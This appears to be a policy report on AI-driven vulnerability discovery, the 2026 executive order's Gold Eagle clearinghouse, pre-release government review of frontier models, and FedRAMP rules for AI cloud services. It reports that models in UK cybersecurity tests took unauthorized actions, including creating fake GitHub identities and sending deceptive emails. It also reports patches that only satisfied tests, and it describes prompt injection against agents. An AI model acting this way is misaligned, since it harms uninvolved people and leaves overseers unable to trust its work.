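The project is in trouble well before then, because the queue reaches 24 flaws after only two months, and at eight a month that is all the maintainers can fix in a 90-day disclosure window. From then on, any flaw that joins the end of the queue will pass its publication deadline before anyone fixes it. Doubling the repairs to 16 a month would only slow the queue's growth to four flaws a month.

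Anthropic's totals follow the same pattern. Garrity found 421 patches on its dashboard in September, and by November there were 629, or roughly 100 more a month. That left 4,458 reported flaws without a patch. At that pace, maintainers would need more than three years to clear them, even if Anthropic reported nothing else. In those two months, the ledger's count of reported flaws rose by almost 2,800. The three-year estimate is an average over 680 projects, so some will finish in weeks and others may never catch up.

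AI can also write the patches, but few succeeded in a test at the software company 1Password. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 patch six serious and complicated flaws. They counted a patch as successful only if it blocked every known route of attack and did not wrongly change how the program behaved. The models often fixed only some of the vulnerable code, or added a check that satisfied the tests but left the cause in place.

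Newer models may do better, and most flaws are probably easier than these six. But each patch would still have to wait for review by someone who knows the code.

### Which flaws to fix first

Attackers exploit only about 1.4% of recorded software flaws, according to VulnCheck figures in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (Clubic, 2026). VulnCheck counted 93,450 new CVE entries in 2026 by November 9, and 1.4% of those would be about 1,300.

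A water utility might have 500 known flaws in its software and enough staff time to fix 50. At the average rate, attackers would exploit about seven of the 500. If the utility picked 50 at random, it could expect to fix fewer than one of those seven. A perfect ranking would put all seven first, leaving time to fix 43 others. Real rankings are less accurate, but one that put five of the seven in the top 50 would still be far more useful than fixing flaws in the order they arrived.

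Severity ratings are not enough for this. Garrity found that Claude rated 91.5% of flaws high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3% of the same flaws. A rating that applies to nine in ten flaws is little help in choosing among them. The utility would do better to ask whether attackers are already using a flaw, whether they can reach the affected system from the internet, and what would stop working if they got in.

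VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 CVE-listed flaws it could credit to Anthropic, and argues that this undercuts Anthropic's warnings. The low number is weak evidence either way, because attackers may have ignored the other flaws as unimportant, or maintainers may have patched them in time, which was the purpose of the project.

### What Executive Order 14409 requires

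Section 2 of the June 2026 order assigns work to federal agencies and requires nothing of companies. The White House set these deadlines, counting from June 2:

| Who must act | What they must do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Committee on National Security Systems | Prioritize the defense of national security systems | 30 days |
| Secretary of War | Prioritize the defense of the department's own systems | 30 days |
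| Homeland Security, through CISA | Issue binding directives to civilian agencies, expand services that support AI-enabled defense, and help agencies, states and infrastructure operators get security tools | 30 days |
| Treasury, consulting the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director | Form a clearinghouse for software flaws with companies that volunteer | 30 days |
| Office of Management and Budget | Find out whether existing grants could fund developers of AI that detects flaws | 30 days |
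| Office of Personnel Management | Expand the hiring of cybersecurity specialists through the US Tech Force | 60 days |

Participation is voluntary. A company may report flaws it has found to the clearinghouse, supply a model for scanning, or have its engineers help with repairs.

The main directive to follow was Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which CISA (2026) issued on June 10. It combines and revises two older directives, and directs agencies to fix high-risk flaws quickly and defer the others. CyberScoop reported that if a flaw meets all four of the directive's risk criteria, an agency has three days to fix it and must check whether an attacker has already got in. Agencies had 60 days to update their procedures and 180 days, until December 7, 2026, to start meeting the repair deadlines.

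The directive does not apply directly to federal contractors, but *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026) explains that agencies must review their contracts with the firms that support or operate their systems. An agency could therefore make the three-day deadline enforceable by writing it into a contractor's next contract.

### Gold Eagle

The White House (2026) announced the clearinghouse on July 14, 12 days after the deadline for forming it, and said it was already receiving and ranking flaws. Under the order, Gold Eagle should coordinate scanning so that different teams don't search the same code. It should also find and confirm flaws, and coordinate repairs and the distribution of patches.

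The Treasury manages Gold Eagle, with contributions from CISA, the rest of the Department of Homeland Security and the Pentagon, according to CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*. Open-source groups and operators of critical infrastructure also take part, and officials said they would use Mythos and models from other companies to look for flaws. The announcement did not name the participating companies or explain how Gold Eagle would choose software to test, according to Mayer Brown's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026). It also did not specify how long findings would stay confidential, or whether any participant had promised to write or install patches.

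K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) describes a new platform that collects AI-generated reports and passes selected ones to VINCE, an existing website where finders, software makers and coordinators can discuss a flaw in private. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University has run VINCE since 2020 and has coordinated disclosures since 1988. Cybersecurity Dive instead describes VINCE as the place where reports are first submitted. In both accounts, the center's staff receive the reports that need coordination.

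At the launch, officials were still building a way to tell affected companies about flaws without leaks, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. Carnegie Mellon's institute has some advantages as a custodian because it is a federally funded research center, which must stay free of conflicts of interest and generally may not compete with private firms.

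The legal protection is less certain. Officials rely on the 2015 information-sharing law, but K&L Gates warns companies not to assume that a report sent through a university's platform counts as sharing with the federal government. *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026) cites a cybersecurity lawyer who said that submitting flaws could expose a bank to regulators or lawsuits. Before submitting anything, a company should ask in writing which protections apply. It can also consider a separate federal program, Protected Critical Infrastructure Information, which shields government-validated submissions from public records requests and regulatory use.

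Little is public about what Gold Eagle has achieved, and the launch announcement gave no figures. On August 14, CISA described it as software that takes in AI-generated reports, checks them and removes duplicates. That month, Cybersecurity Dive still found its value unclear. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security and a coauthor of international standards on handling flaws, wants the government to record a baseline now because she says nobody will ever know otherwise whether Gold Eagle helped.

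### The experts' objections

Moussouris told Cybersecurity Dive that the CERT Coordination Center does not have enough funded analysts for a program of this size, so reports could wait weeks or months. The backlog figures support her concern. A clearinghouse that only checks reports faster will deliver them sooner to maintainers who are already behind. The government says a team of industry and government engineers will help fix flaws as well as rank them. That is the right kind of help, but its value depends on the team's size, which officials did not give.

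She also doubts that Gold Eagle can do much to coordinate scanning, since independent researchers around the world will keep searching whatever they like. She thinks the government could more realistically coordinate its own agencies' scans.

Another objection is that Gold Eagle overlaps with existing systems. The CVE list already gives each flaw a common name, though American Banker's *A cyberdefense 'pillar' for banks faces 'existential crisis'* (2026) reports that experts at a March conference warned it was buckling under new pressures. Industry has also recently started several coordination projects, including Lightwell from IBM and Red Hat, Akrites from the Linux Foundation, and Athena from the software security firm Chainguard. Noah Ringler, a former AI policy lead at Homeland Security, questioned why the government did not put more resources into existing structures. Alex Stamos, the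 security chief at the software firm Corridor, would restaff CISA and rebuild its relationships with industry.

Supporters can reply that Gold Eagle uses VINCE instead of replacing it, and that a CVE number identifies a flaw but does not ensure that anyone repairs it. Dan Lorenc, who runs Chainguard, does not expect people to report to Gold Eagle first, but thinks it could handle flaws that need national coordination. This division of labor seems reasonable, though it would be easier to follow if the government published rules on where to report which flaws.

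The risk of theft is harder to address. A database of unpatched flaws would let a thief attack many organizations at once, and Moussouris calls it a "juicy target". Passing only selected reports to VINCE limits what a thief could steal there, but the new platform collects all the reports and would still be a target. Gold Eagle could reduce the damage from a breach by storing as little detail as possible and deleting it once a patch is out.

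Critics also question the Treasury's leading role. The Treasury has some reason to be involved because large banks were among the first users of Mythos, but researchers and software makers have spent decades building trust with CERT and CISA. CISA has confirmed in a fact sheet that it helps to run Gold Eagle, which partly addresses this concern.

Shane Barney, a former security chief at US Citizenship and Immigration Services, told GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* that getting industry to participate could be one of Gold Eagle's biggest challenges. Supporters in the same article see Gold Eagle as a way to make cyber defense more equal, by sharing the flaws AI models find with people who could not have found them themselves.

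Even skeptics mostly like this last idea. Lorenc thinks the government has an important role in telling people about a flaw and what to do about it. Intelligence agencies may know which flaws foreign attackers are trying to exploit, while individual maintainers usually don't.

### What small operators receive

The order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities but gives them no money and no right to any service. CISA must "facilitate access" to security tools for them, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". The grant review is for developers of detection tools, and the extra specialists will work for federal agencies. K&L Gates says small operators "may see" more access to tools and new expectations about how quickly they report and fix flaws.

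For now, a rural hospital mostly has the same help it had before the order. Its suppliers send patches, and CISA publishes warnings and a list of flaws that attackers are known to have used, but the hospital still has to do most of the work itself.

If a hospital's infusion pump contains the wolfSSL library, the hospital cannot install wolfSSL's patch itself and may not know that the pump uses the library. It has to wait for the manufacturer's update, then find a time when nurses can do without the pump. Operators cannot patch some specialized equipment at all and have to reduce the risk another way, for example by moving the device to a separate network.

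Gold Eagle could help this hospital most by sending a short notice that names the pump, links to the manufacturer's update and explains what to do in the meantime. Access to a frontier model would help less, because it would find more flaws when the hospital cannot deal with the ones it already has. While it waits, the hospital can check its equipment against CISA's list of exploited flaws, and ask for a list of software components and a repair deadline in its next purchase contract. It should also require multi-factor authentication, which helps even when a patch is months away.

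## Giving governments access to AI models before release

Gold Eagle looks for flaws in software that people already use. Section 3 of the same executive order invites developers to let the government examine the most capable AI models before release. Participation is formally voluntary, but by the time officials finished the framework, the government had cut off public access to one company's models and persuaded another to delay a launch.

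### The procedure in Section 3

The White House gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to design a procedure with four steps:

1. Benchmarking: agencies use classified tests to measure a model's advanced cyber capabilities and decide how capable a covered frontier model has to be. A developer can ask about a model that is still in development.
2. Designation: the NSA's director decides whether a model qualifies, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, CISA's director and others. Agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a developer has no right to see them.
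3. Government access: the developer may give the government the model for up to 30 days.
4. Trusted partners: the developer and the government together choose organizations to receive the model early, partly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days count back from the release to trusted partners, not from the public launch. If a developer plans to give partners a model on March 1, 2027, the government's access could begin on January 30. The order does not limit how long partners can have the model before the public does, so the public could wait much longer than a month.

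President Trump had declined to sign a very similar order less than two weeks earlier because he was concerned it would stifle innovation. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, the only substantive change was to cut the government's access from 90 days to 30. The firm also notes that classified thresholds let officials widen or narrow the review without telling the public. A developer can't run the government's tests itself, so it may not know whether its model is covered until it asks the government.

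Section 3 ends with a clause that prevents officials from using that section to require a license, but the order leaves agencies' other legal powers intact, including the power to control exports.

### What is known of the framework

The administration finished the framework on time and went over it with companies at the White House on August 4. It does not plan to publish it. Most of what outsiders know comes from people whom officials briefed, as reported in Axios' *Scoop* (2026):

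- It covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition.
- It excludes open models, and states that nothing in it restricts them after release.
- During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it, and employees have limited access.
- Officials from several agencies carry out the review.

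Officials also encouraged companies to submit models that are nearly ready for release. This spares the government from testing versions that will soon change, but leaves developers little time to fix any problems the testers find.

No official list of participants exists. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia among the companies at the meeting and reports that attendees agreed to the arrangement. Agreeing at a meeting is a weaker commitment than signing a contract or handing over a model.

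The best evidence that anyone has used the procedure comes from a lawsuit. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued four agencies under the Freedom of Information Act for the framework and related documents. On October 30 the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, but it had to describe them. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarizes the descriptions. One record is the framework, which is seven pages long and dated July 31. Another 28 are messages in which the government told AI developers which trusted partners it had cleared for early access to a covered model. The messages date from June 25 to September 17, so officials were clearing partners five weeks before they finished the framework and continued for weeks afterwards. The descriptions do not identify the developers or the models.

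One of the government's reasons for refusing, an exemption that protects properly classified information, may be hard to defend. According to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), a White House official who declined to describe the framework in August reportedly said, "Just because things are unclassified that doesn’t mean we are going to broadcast them".

### Models the government held back

In the first case, the government used its export control powers rather than Section 3. The Commerce Department sent Anthropic a directive on June 12, ten days after the order. Protect Democracy says that public access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 ended worldwide within 90 minutes, and that the government had never before used this authority to control access to an AI model. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the directive as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5. Americans presumably lost access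 too because Anthropic could not separate them from foreign users that quickly. Trusted partners chosen by government agencies regained access to Mythos 5 first, and Commerce lifted the controls on both models on June 30.

OpenAI's case was closer to the procedure in the order. On June 26 the company released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had given the government. It had planned an open launch, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the change "bad news". The administration approved a broad launch by July 8, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, so the delay was about 12 days. OpenAI had complied with a request, but it knew what had happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier.

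### How this compares with the testing agreements

Anthropic and OpenAI have let the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test their models before release since 2024, and in May 2026 many other leading developers agreed to do the same, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank. The UK AI Security Institute does similar work.

| | Section 3 framework | US center | UK institute |
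|---|---|---|---|
| What testers examine | Advanced cyber capabilities, using classified tests | National security risks, mainly cyber, biological and chemical | Dangerous capabilities, and the safeguards meant to contain them |
| Who sees the results | Several federal agencies; the developer "as appropriate" | The center and the developer, plus whatever either publishes | The institute and the developer, plus whatever either publishes |
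| Fixing the developer's safeguards | The order does not require it | OpenAI fixed two flaws the center found | OpenAI fixed some of the weaknesses the institute found |
| Withdrawing | No penalty in the order | Voluntary | Voluntary |

The fixes in the table date from 2025. In September of that year, OpenAI reported that the US center had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. An attacker could have combined them with prompt injection to take control of whatever the agent could access during a session. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. It also said that the UK institute had sent it more than a dozen reports on its safeguards against biological misuse, and that some of these reports led to engineering fixes. These are the company's own accounts, but they show how testing can help a developer. The Section 3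 procedure is less useful to a developer than a bug report because it focuses on whether a model is dangerous enough to be covered.

Because the agreements are voluntary, a developer can decline to submit its next model, and a government can decline to test it. Leaving does not undo earlier tests, so a developer that may want to leave should agree beforehand on when the testers must delete their copies of the model and what they may do with their findings.

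Testing can also cause harm. In July 2026, during the UK institute's cybersecurity tests, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT‑5.6 Sol took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations. Nolan reports that the models created fake identities on the code-sharing site GitHub and sent deceptive emails, and that Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and turned off key safeguards. Testers have good reasons to do both, since they learn little about the abilities of a model that refuses every request, but doing both at once is risky. The institute is now building new network controls and real-time monitoring.

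According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), it was still unresolved in October whether the American framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. A developer that works with both the US and the UK should get an answer in writing before it promises the UK institute an unreleased model.

### What a developer has to decide

Testers can send questions to a model on the developer's servers, or they can receive a copy of the weights. Sending questions is usually enough to find out whether the model can write a working attack, and it leaves the developer in control of the weights. Testers need a version without the usual refusals to measure what the model can do, and the finished version to see whether the safeguards hold. The developer should provide both and label them clearly so that nobody confuses the results of the two.

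The limit on employees' access also needs clarifying. If Nolan is right that it applies to the developer's own staff, a company that submits a model may have to restrict its own use of that model for up to 30 days. This would be expensive for a company whose engineers work with its newest models, but it would also address a gap, because a model can cause damage inside a company before any customer uses it.

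**How to protect the model.** The order mentions protections for confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property, as well as limits on use and disclosure. It does not spell any of them out. A signed agreement should cover at least these points:

- where the model runs, and which people and contractors may use it
- what the government may use it for besides testing
- how soon the government must report a breach or a suspected leak
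- when it must delete its copies and prove that it has done so
- whether the developer receives the results in time to act on them

Jenner & Block's *New AI Executive Order* says these protections will be critical for developers who fear public disclosure requests. The October refusal should reassure them a little. The government withheld the messages about trusted partners partly because the names came from developers' confidential customer lists. One of the exemptions it cited relies on the 2015 sharing law, which could lapse again, so a developer should not depend on that law alone.

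A developer can usually publish who tested a model, which version, when, and what the developer fixed as a result, without revealing a classified score or an unfixed flaw. OpenAI's announcement that it had limited GPT-5.6 at the government's request is a reasonable example. Calling a model "government approved" would be misleading, because a review of its cyber capabilities does not establish that it is safe to use in a hospital, for example.

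### Voluntary access, a legal duty or no access

The James Madison Institute argues that the government can get what it needs through voluntary testing at the US center. If officials could block a release, they might demand political concessions, such as changes to answers they dislike. Voluntary testing also has a good record, including the ChatGPT Agent fixes.

The weakness of this argument is that the current arrangement may not be voluntary. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls it a de facto involuntary licensing regime, and cites the treatment of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. The Center for American Progress reaches much the same conclusion from the left. Both are right that developers are under pressure, but the pressure comes mainly from export controls, which the government would still have if it scrapped the framework. Developers would then face the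 same threat with no agreed procedure for avoiding it.

Supporters of a legal duty want Congress to write the rules. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research group, considers companies' voluntary reports insufficient and wants mandatory incident reporting, power to investigate serious incidents, and more insight into how developers use models internally. Representative Lori Trahan has co-sponsored a bipartisan bill, the FRONTIER Act, that would put oversight in a civilian-led federal framework. The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, but would make the restriction temporary and add mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, OpenAI has also proposed federal legislation and a stronger US center,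 though its plan would override state AI laws.

Opponents can reply that a law would give officials more power to abuse, and that legislation moves too slowly for models that change every few months. The stalled renewal of the 2015 information-sharing law supports the second objection. The first is weaker, because the government has already shown it can cut off a model without a new law. A statute with court review would at least let the developer appeal. Just Security adds that a mandatory permit system would need statutory backing anyway, and that courts would quickly stop one without it.

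Others want the government to have much less early access, or none. *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), by the risk analysis firm RANE, warns that limits on releases and exports could slow American companies and help their Chinese rivals. OpenAI said that early government access should not become the long-term default. The framework also does nothing to slow Chinese developers. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026) that it "was never going to be the right tool" for Chinese open models such as Kimi K3 and Qwen. Handing over a model also creates another place from which someone could steal it.

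A delay of 12 days, or even 30, seems a small drawback if defenders use the time to fix flaws, which was also the idea behind Project Glasswing, but it is hard to justify if the model only waits in a queue. Keeping the weights on the developer's servers removes much of the added risk of theft. The competitive harm from an export ban is harder to dismiss because the ban has no 30-day limit.

Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that a coalition from the left and right wants the framework published, and that open-source developers mostly missed the preview. A small company can't prepare for rules it has never seen, while its largest competitors have discussed them with the White House. Keeping the tests themselves secret makes sense, because a developer that knew the questions could train its model to do badly on them. But that doesn't justify hiding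 the rules on who may apply, how long a review takes and how officials choose trusted partners.

### How cooperation with Anthropic broke down

Anthropic sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant to keep untrustworthy products out of government systems.

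Two courts have since reached different results. In August 2026, a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25, a federal appeals court voted 2–1 to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, November 2026) reports that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on October 13, according to *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (The Next Web, October 2026). The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

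Each side has a serious point. A military that relies on a model needs to know that the supplier won't change it or withdraw it during an operation. But every developer of a closed model can influence the model through updates, so the majority's reasoning could apply to Anthropic's competitors too. If a company risks this label by asking for limits on use, others will be reluctant to ask. The Center for American Progress notes that OpenAI signed a contract for classified work the day after the government acted against Anthropic.

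The case bears directly on Section 3. The NSA official who decides whether Anthropic's models are covered works within the Pentagon, which called the company a supply-chain risk. This does not prove that the June export controls were retaliation, and the Center for American Progress, a harsh critic of the administration, concedes that they may have been legitimate. But without published criteria, outsiders have no good way to tell whether a decision was made for security reasons or as punishment.

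Other developers can reduce the risk of disputes by agreeing on permitted uses before handing over a model and by keeping testing separate from military contracts. An agreement that lets the NSA test a model for 30 days and then requires the agency to delete it leaves less to dispute than one that allows any lawful use.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4, 2026, President Trump announced a task force to coordinate the federal government's work on AI. He called it the Super Intelligence Force. Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists these members:

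- Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who leads it
- Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer protection law
- Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer
- Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management, the government's personnel agency

Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, describes Clayton and Ferguson as joint heads of the task force, which reports to the president and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Its stated aims are to keep the United States in the lead and protect Americans' interests. It is to consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies.

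The announcement came days after Trump said AI companies had signed a voluntary accord, which the Associated Press describes as a way for the industry to police itself. None of the named members are from the Treasury or CISA, which share responsibility for Section 3 with the NSA, and the announced tasks do not include reviewing models. A developer with a model to submit should therefore still start with the Office of the National Cyber Director, which has been receiving the lists of proposed partners.

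## Running AI workloads on clouds approved for the US government

Federal agencies also want to use AI models, and they need cloud services secure enough to run those models on agency data. FedRAMP reviews cloud services for the whole federal government, and the Defense Department adds its own rules. These reviews cover ordinary cloud security in detail but include few controls against attacks that work through the text a model reads.

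### How FedRAMP works

The General Services Administration runs FedRAMP, which was about ten years old when Congress wrote it into law in the FedRAMP Authorization Act at the end of 2022. In July 2024 the White House budget office replaced the program's guidance. According to FedRAMP's *Updating to 2026 Rules*, the new guidance called for more approved services and automated reviews, and discouraged FedRAMP from pushing companies to build separate government clouds.

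Before an agency can use a cloud service, FedRAMP must certify the service, and the agency must then sign an "authorization to operate", which accepts the risk of using it for particular data. FedRAMP used to call its own decision an authorization too. It changed the word in 2026 to avoid confusion, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026) explains, but many companies still advertise a "FedRAMP authorization".

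By law, agencies should presume that a certified service is secure enough. FedRAMP's *Agency Use* (2026), a preview of the current rules, barred agencies from adding security requirements unless the agency's head or a delegate found a demonstrable need. This spares a provider from proving the same things to dozens of agencies, but a mistake by FedRAMP can spread to all of them.

FedRAMP has replaced its three impact levels, which reflected how much harm a breach could do, with four classes:

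| Class | Old impact level | Typical use | Controls on the older route | Automated checks per indicator under 20x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | Entry level for new providers | No list of its own | Optional |
| B | Low (limited harm) | Small or lightly used services | 155 | At least 1 recommended |
| C | Moderate (serious harm) | Services that a whole agency uses | 322 | At least 2 required |
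| D | High (severe or catastrophic harm) | Mission-critical services | 409 | At least 4 required |

The typical uses of Classes B to D come from *FedRAMP Controls*, a guide by the consultancy Elevate. The control counts come from the lists that FedRAMP (2026) published in June. Each list omits the old requirement for a written plan to fix known weaknesses, so it is one control shorter than in 2023, when FedRAMP's *Rev 5 Transition Overview Presentation* gave totals of 156, 323 and 410.

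The older route is called Rev5, after the fifth revision of NIST's control catalog. The newer one, 20x, relies on automated evidence. On either route, a provider seeking Class B or above goes through roughly these steps:

1. The provider lists its service on the FedRAMP Marketplace, a public catalog, and records how the service meets each requirement.
2. An independent assessor that FedRAMP recognizes tests the service. The assessment must be less than three months old when the provider applies, though an assessor can update one that is up to nine months old.
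3. FedRAMP reviews the evidence, which the provider must have checked within the previous seven days.
4. Each agency that wants the service reviews the evidence and signs its own authorization. If an agency sponsors the service on the Rev5 route, that agency signs before FedRAMP certifies.
5. The provider keeps reporting on incidents, software flaws and changes, and has a new independent assessment every year.

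The provider hires and pays the assessor, which gives the assessor a reason to avoid upsetting its client. FedRAMP allows assessors to advise providers but expects them to stay independent enough to challenge a provider's claims and to report disagreements plainly. Under the 2022 law, FedRAMP has proposed that providers report what these assessments cost, according to Mondaq's *FedRAMP Issues Final Proposed Changes to Cloud Authorization Process*.

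Class A requires much less. The provider can submit a recent SOC 2 Type II report, in which an auditor describes how well a company's controls worked over several months. A check by a FedRAMP-recognized assessor is optional. Once a Class A service has a federal customer, the provider has 12 months to start moving to a higher class, according to FedRAMP (2026). An agency should treat Class A as a starting point and keep sensitive records out of it.

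### What 20x changes

On the Rev5 route, a provider mostly explains in writing how it meets each control. Under 20x, FedRAMP defines a set of outcomes, called key security indicators, and the provider writes programs that keep checking whether it achieves them. One indicator covers passwordless login. A provider could check it with a program that counts every hour how many administrator accounts still accept a password.

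Class C providers must also supply at least six months of past results for every indicator, and Class D providers 18 months. New services that haven't run that long can agree to meet this requirement later.

One indicator can correspond to many controls. The staff training indicator in FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) corresponds to at least a dozen controls from the older catalog. Knox Systems, a company that helps software firms get FedRAMP approval, counts 56 indicators at the Low level and 61 at Moderate, though these figures are probably from the pilot. Providers have a lot of freedom in how they test each indicator. FedRAMP writes in *Key Security Indicators* that it is "intentionally vague" about the activities it expects because cloud services differ so much.

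The new rules become mandatory for everyone on January 1, 2027, and FedRAMP will stop accepting new Rev5 applications on June 11, 2027, according to its *Propelling Change* (2026). In *Time for a Change*, the law firm Crowell & Moring expects existing Rev5 certifications to end by the close of 2028. FedRAMP planned to pilot 20x for Class D in late 2026, so providers of mission-critical services still have to use the older Rev5 route.

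### The priority route for AI

FedRAMP first tried to speed up AI approvals in 2024. GSA's *Making access to AI a priority* (2024) announced that up to twelve AI services would get an earlier start but would still have to go through the normal process.

The route that FedRAMP (2025) opened on August 18, 2025 was more ambitious, because it sent AI services through the 20x pilot. It is for chatbots and similar products that federal workers would use routinely. To qualify, a service must:

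- have business features such as single sign-on and access based on a person's role
- keep each customer's data separate, and keep anything a model learns from that data inside the customer's environment unless the customer agrees otherwise
- show demand from at least five large agencies, or have a recommendation from the council of federal chief information officers
- be on GSA's purchasing schedule
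- be able to meet the 20x requirements within two months

None of these criteria concerns how the model responds to hostile text. They select products that agencies want and that can pass quickly.

ChatGPT Enterprise was first on the list, and OpenAI planned to finish at the Low level by early November 2025. But FedRAMP could not meet providers during the government shutdown from October 1 to November 13. The Moderate pilot opened on November 18 and produced its first authorizations on March 6, 2026, according to FedRAMP (2026).

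By November 2026 several AI products had got through or started the process:

- OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise and its programming interface reached the Moderate level around April 2026, as Developments Today's *OpenAI Clears a Key Federal Security Milestone* reported. That was about eight months after the priority route opened, although at a higher level than OpenAI had first planned.
- Google's Gemini for Government has a Class B certification from the pilot, according to Will (2026), in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification*.
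- Perplexity, which sells an AI search engine, was the first company to earn Class C under the full 20x rules. Applications opened on August 31, and EconoTimes' *FedRAMP Lists Perplexity’s Platform as Class C Certified* (2026) gives a status date of October 28. The formal stage therefore took less than two months, not counting Perplexity's preparation.
- Vannevar, which makes AI software for homeland security, reached the High level in June 2026 through a partnership with Knox Systems, as Edwards (2026), in *Vannevar Earns FedRAMP High Authorization for AI-Driven Tech*, reported.
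- Anthropic has begun the 20x process for a product of its own.

A provider can add a new model to a service that is already approved. OpenAI did this with GPT-5.6 in August 2026, weeks after one of the GPT-5.6 models helped carry out an autonomous attack, according to *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (Kelley, 2026). FedRAMP assesses how well a service protects data, and the same protections can apply however well or badly the model behaves.

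### The Defense Department's impact levels

The Defense Department has its own scale for cloud services. The numbers skip because the department merged some of the original levels.

| Level | Data it permits | Main extra protection |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Public information and other unclassified data without special handling rules | Little beyond FedRAMP's Moderate controls |
| 4 | Controlled unclassified information, such as export-controlled designs or medical records | Additional defense controls, and strong separation from other customers |
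| 5 | More sensitive controlled information, and unclassified national security systems | Physical separation from customers outside the federal government |
| 6 | Classified information up to Secret | A separate environment for classified work, with cleared staff |

A service approved for one level can also hold data from lower levels, but not from higher ones. A chatbot that drafts public press releases could run at Level 2. If it also reads maintenance records for a weapon system, it probably needs Level 4 or 5. The scale does not cover Top Secret work.

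Precision Federal, a consultancy, lists Amazon's Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI as available at Levels 4 and 5, with models including Claude and Gemini. It says new model versions arrive on Amazon's government cloud weeks to months after the commercial release. A cloud company's approval for Level 5 may not cover its newest AI service, so a buyer should confirm the level with the provider for each model and region.

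### An agency chatbot and its boundary

Suppose a civilian agency wants a chatbot that answers staff questions using internal records, such as travel rules, past grant decisions and some personnel files. It plans to build the chatbot on a commercial cloud with a Class C certification.

A program first splits the records into short passages and stores them in a searchable index. When an employee asks a question, the application finds the most relevant passages and sends them to the model with the question. The model writes an answer, and the application stores the whole exchange.

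The authorization boundary is the line around the components that an authorization has assessed. FedRAMP's *2025.05 20x Minimum Assessment Scope* (2025) set out a useful test for drawing it. A component is inside if it is likely to handle federal information, or likely to affect that information's confidentiality, integrity or availability. By this test, most of the chatbot is inside:

| Component | Inside the boundary? | Reason |
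|---|---|---|
| Model endpoint (the address where the application sends each question) | Yes | It receives the question and passages from the records |
| Stored prompts and answers | Yes | Employees wrote the prompts, and the answers repeat parts of the records |
| Document index | Yes | It contains the text of the records, and numerical summaries that can reveal some of that text |
| Fine-tuned weights | Yes, if the agency trained them on its records | The model may repeat what it learned |
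| Outside tools, such as web search | Usually | They may receive text from the agency, and what they return can change the model's behavior |

The agency should look for the exact model service on the Marketplace, not just the cloud company's name. This became easier in November 2026, when FedRAMP began listing each certified service within a product, along with the date it became available, and added a tab for third-party resources.

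LogicGate, a compliance software company, reports that FedRAMP's proposed definition of federal customer data left out usage statistics and other data the provider generates. A count of the questions employees asked on Monday would fall outside the definition. But an error log that copies the text of a failed question contains the employee's own words, so the agency should treat it like the stored prompts.

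Outside tools are the most difficult to secure. If an employee asks about a colleague's medical leave and the chatbot turns the question into a web search, the search company receives sensitive information. FedRAMP's *Minimum Assessment Scope* (2026) requires a provider to document how and why it uses such a third party and how it limits the effect on federal data. The agency should do the same for tools it adds itself. Even a tool that receives nothing from the agency can pose a risk, because a web page it fetches may contain a prompt injection. If the chatbot only needs internal records, leaving out web search is the simplest solution.

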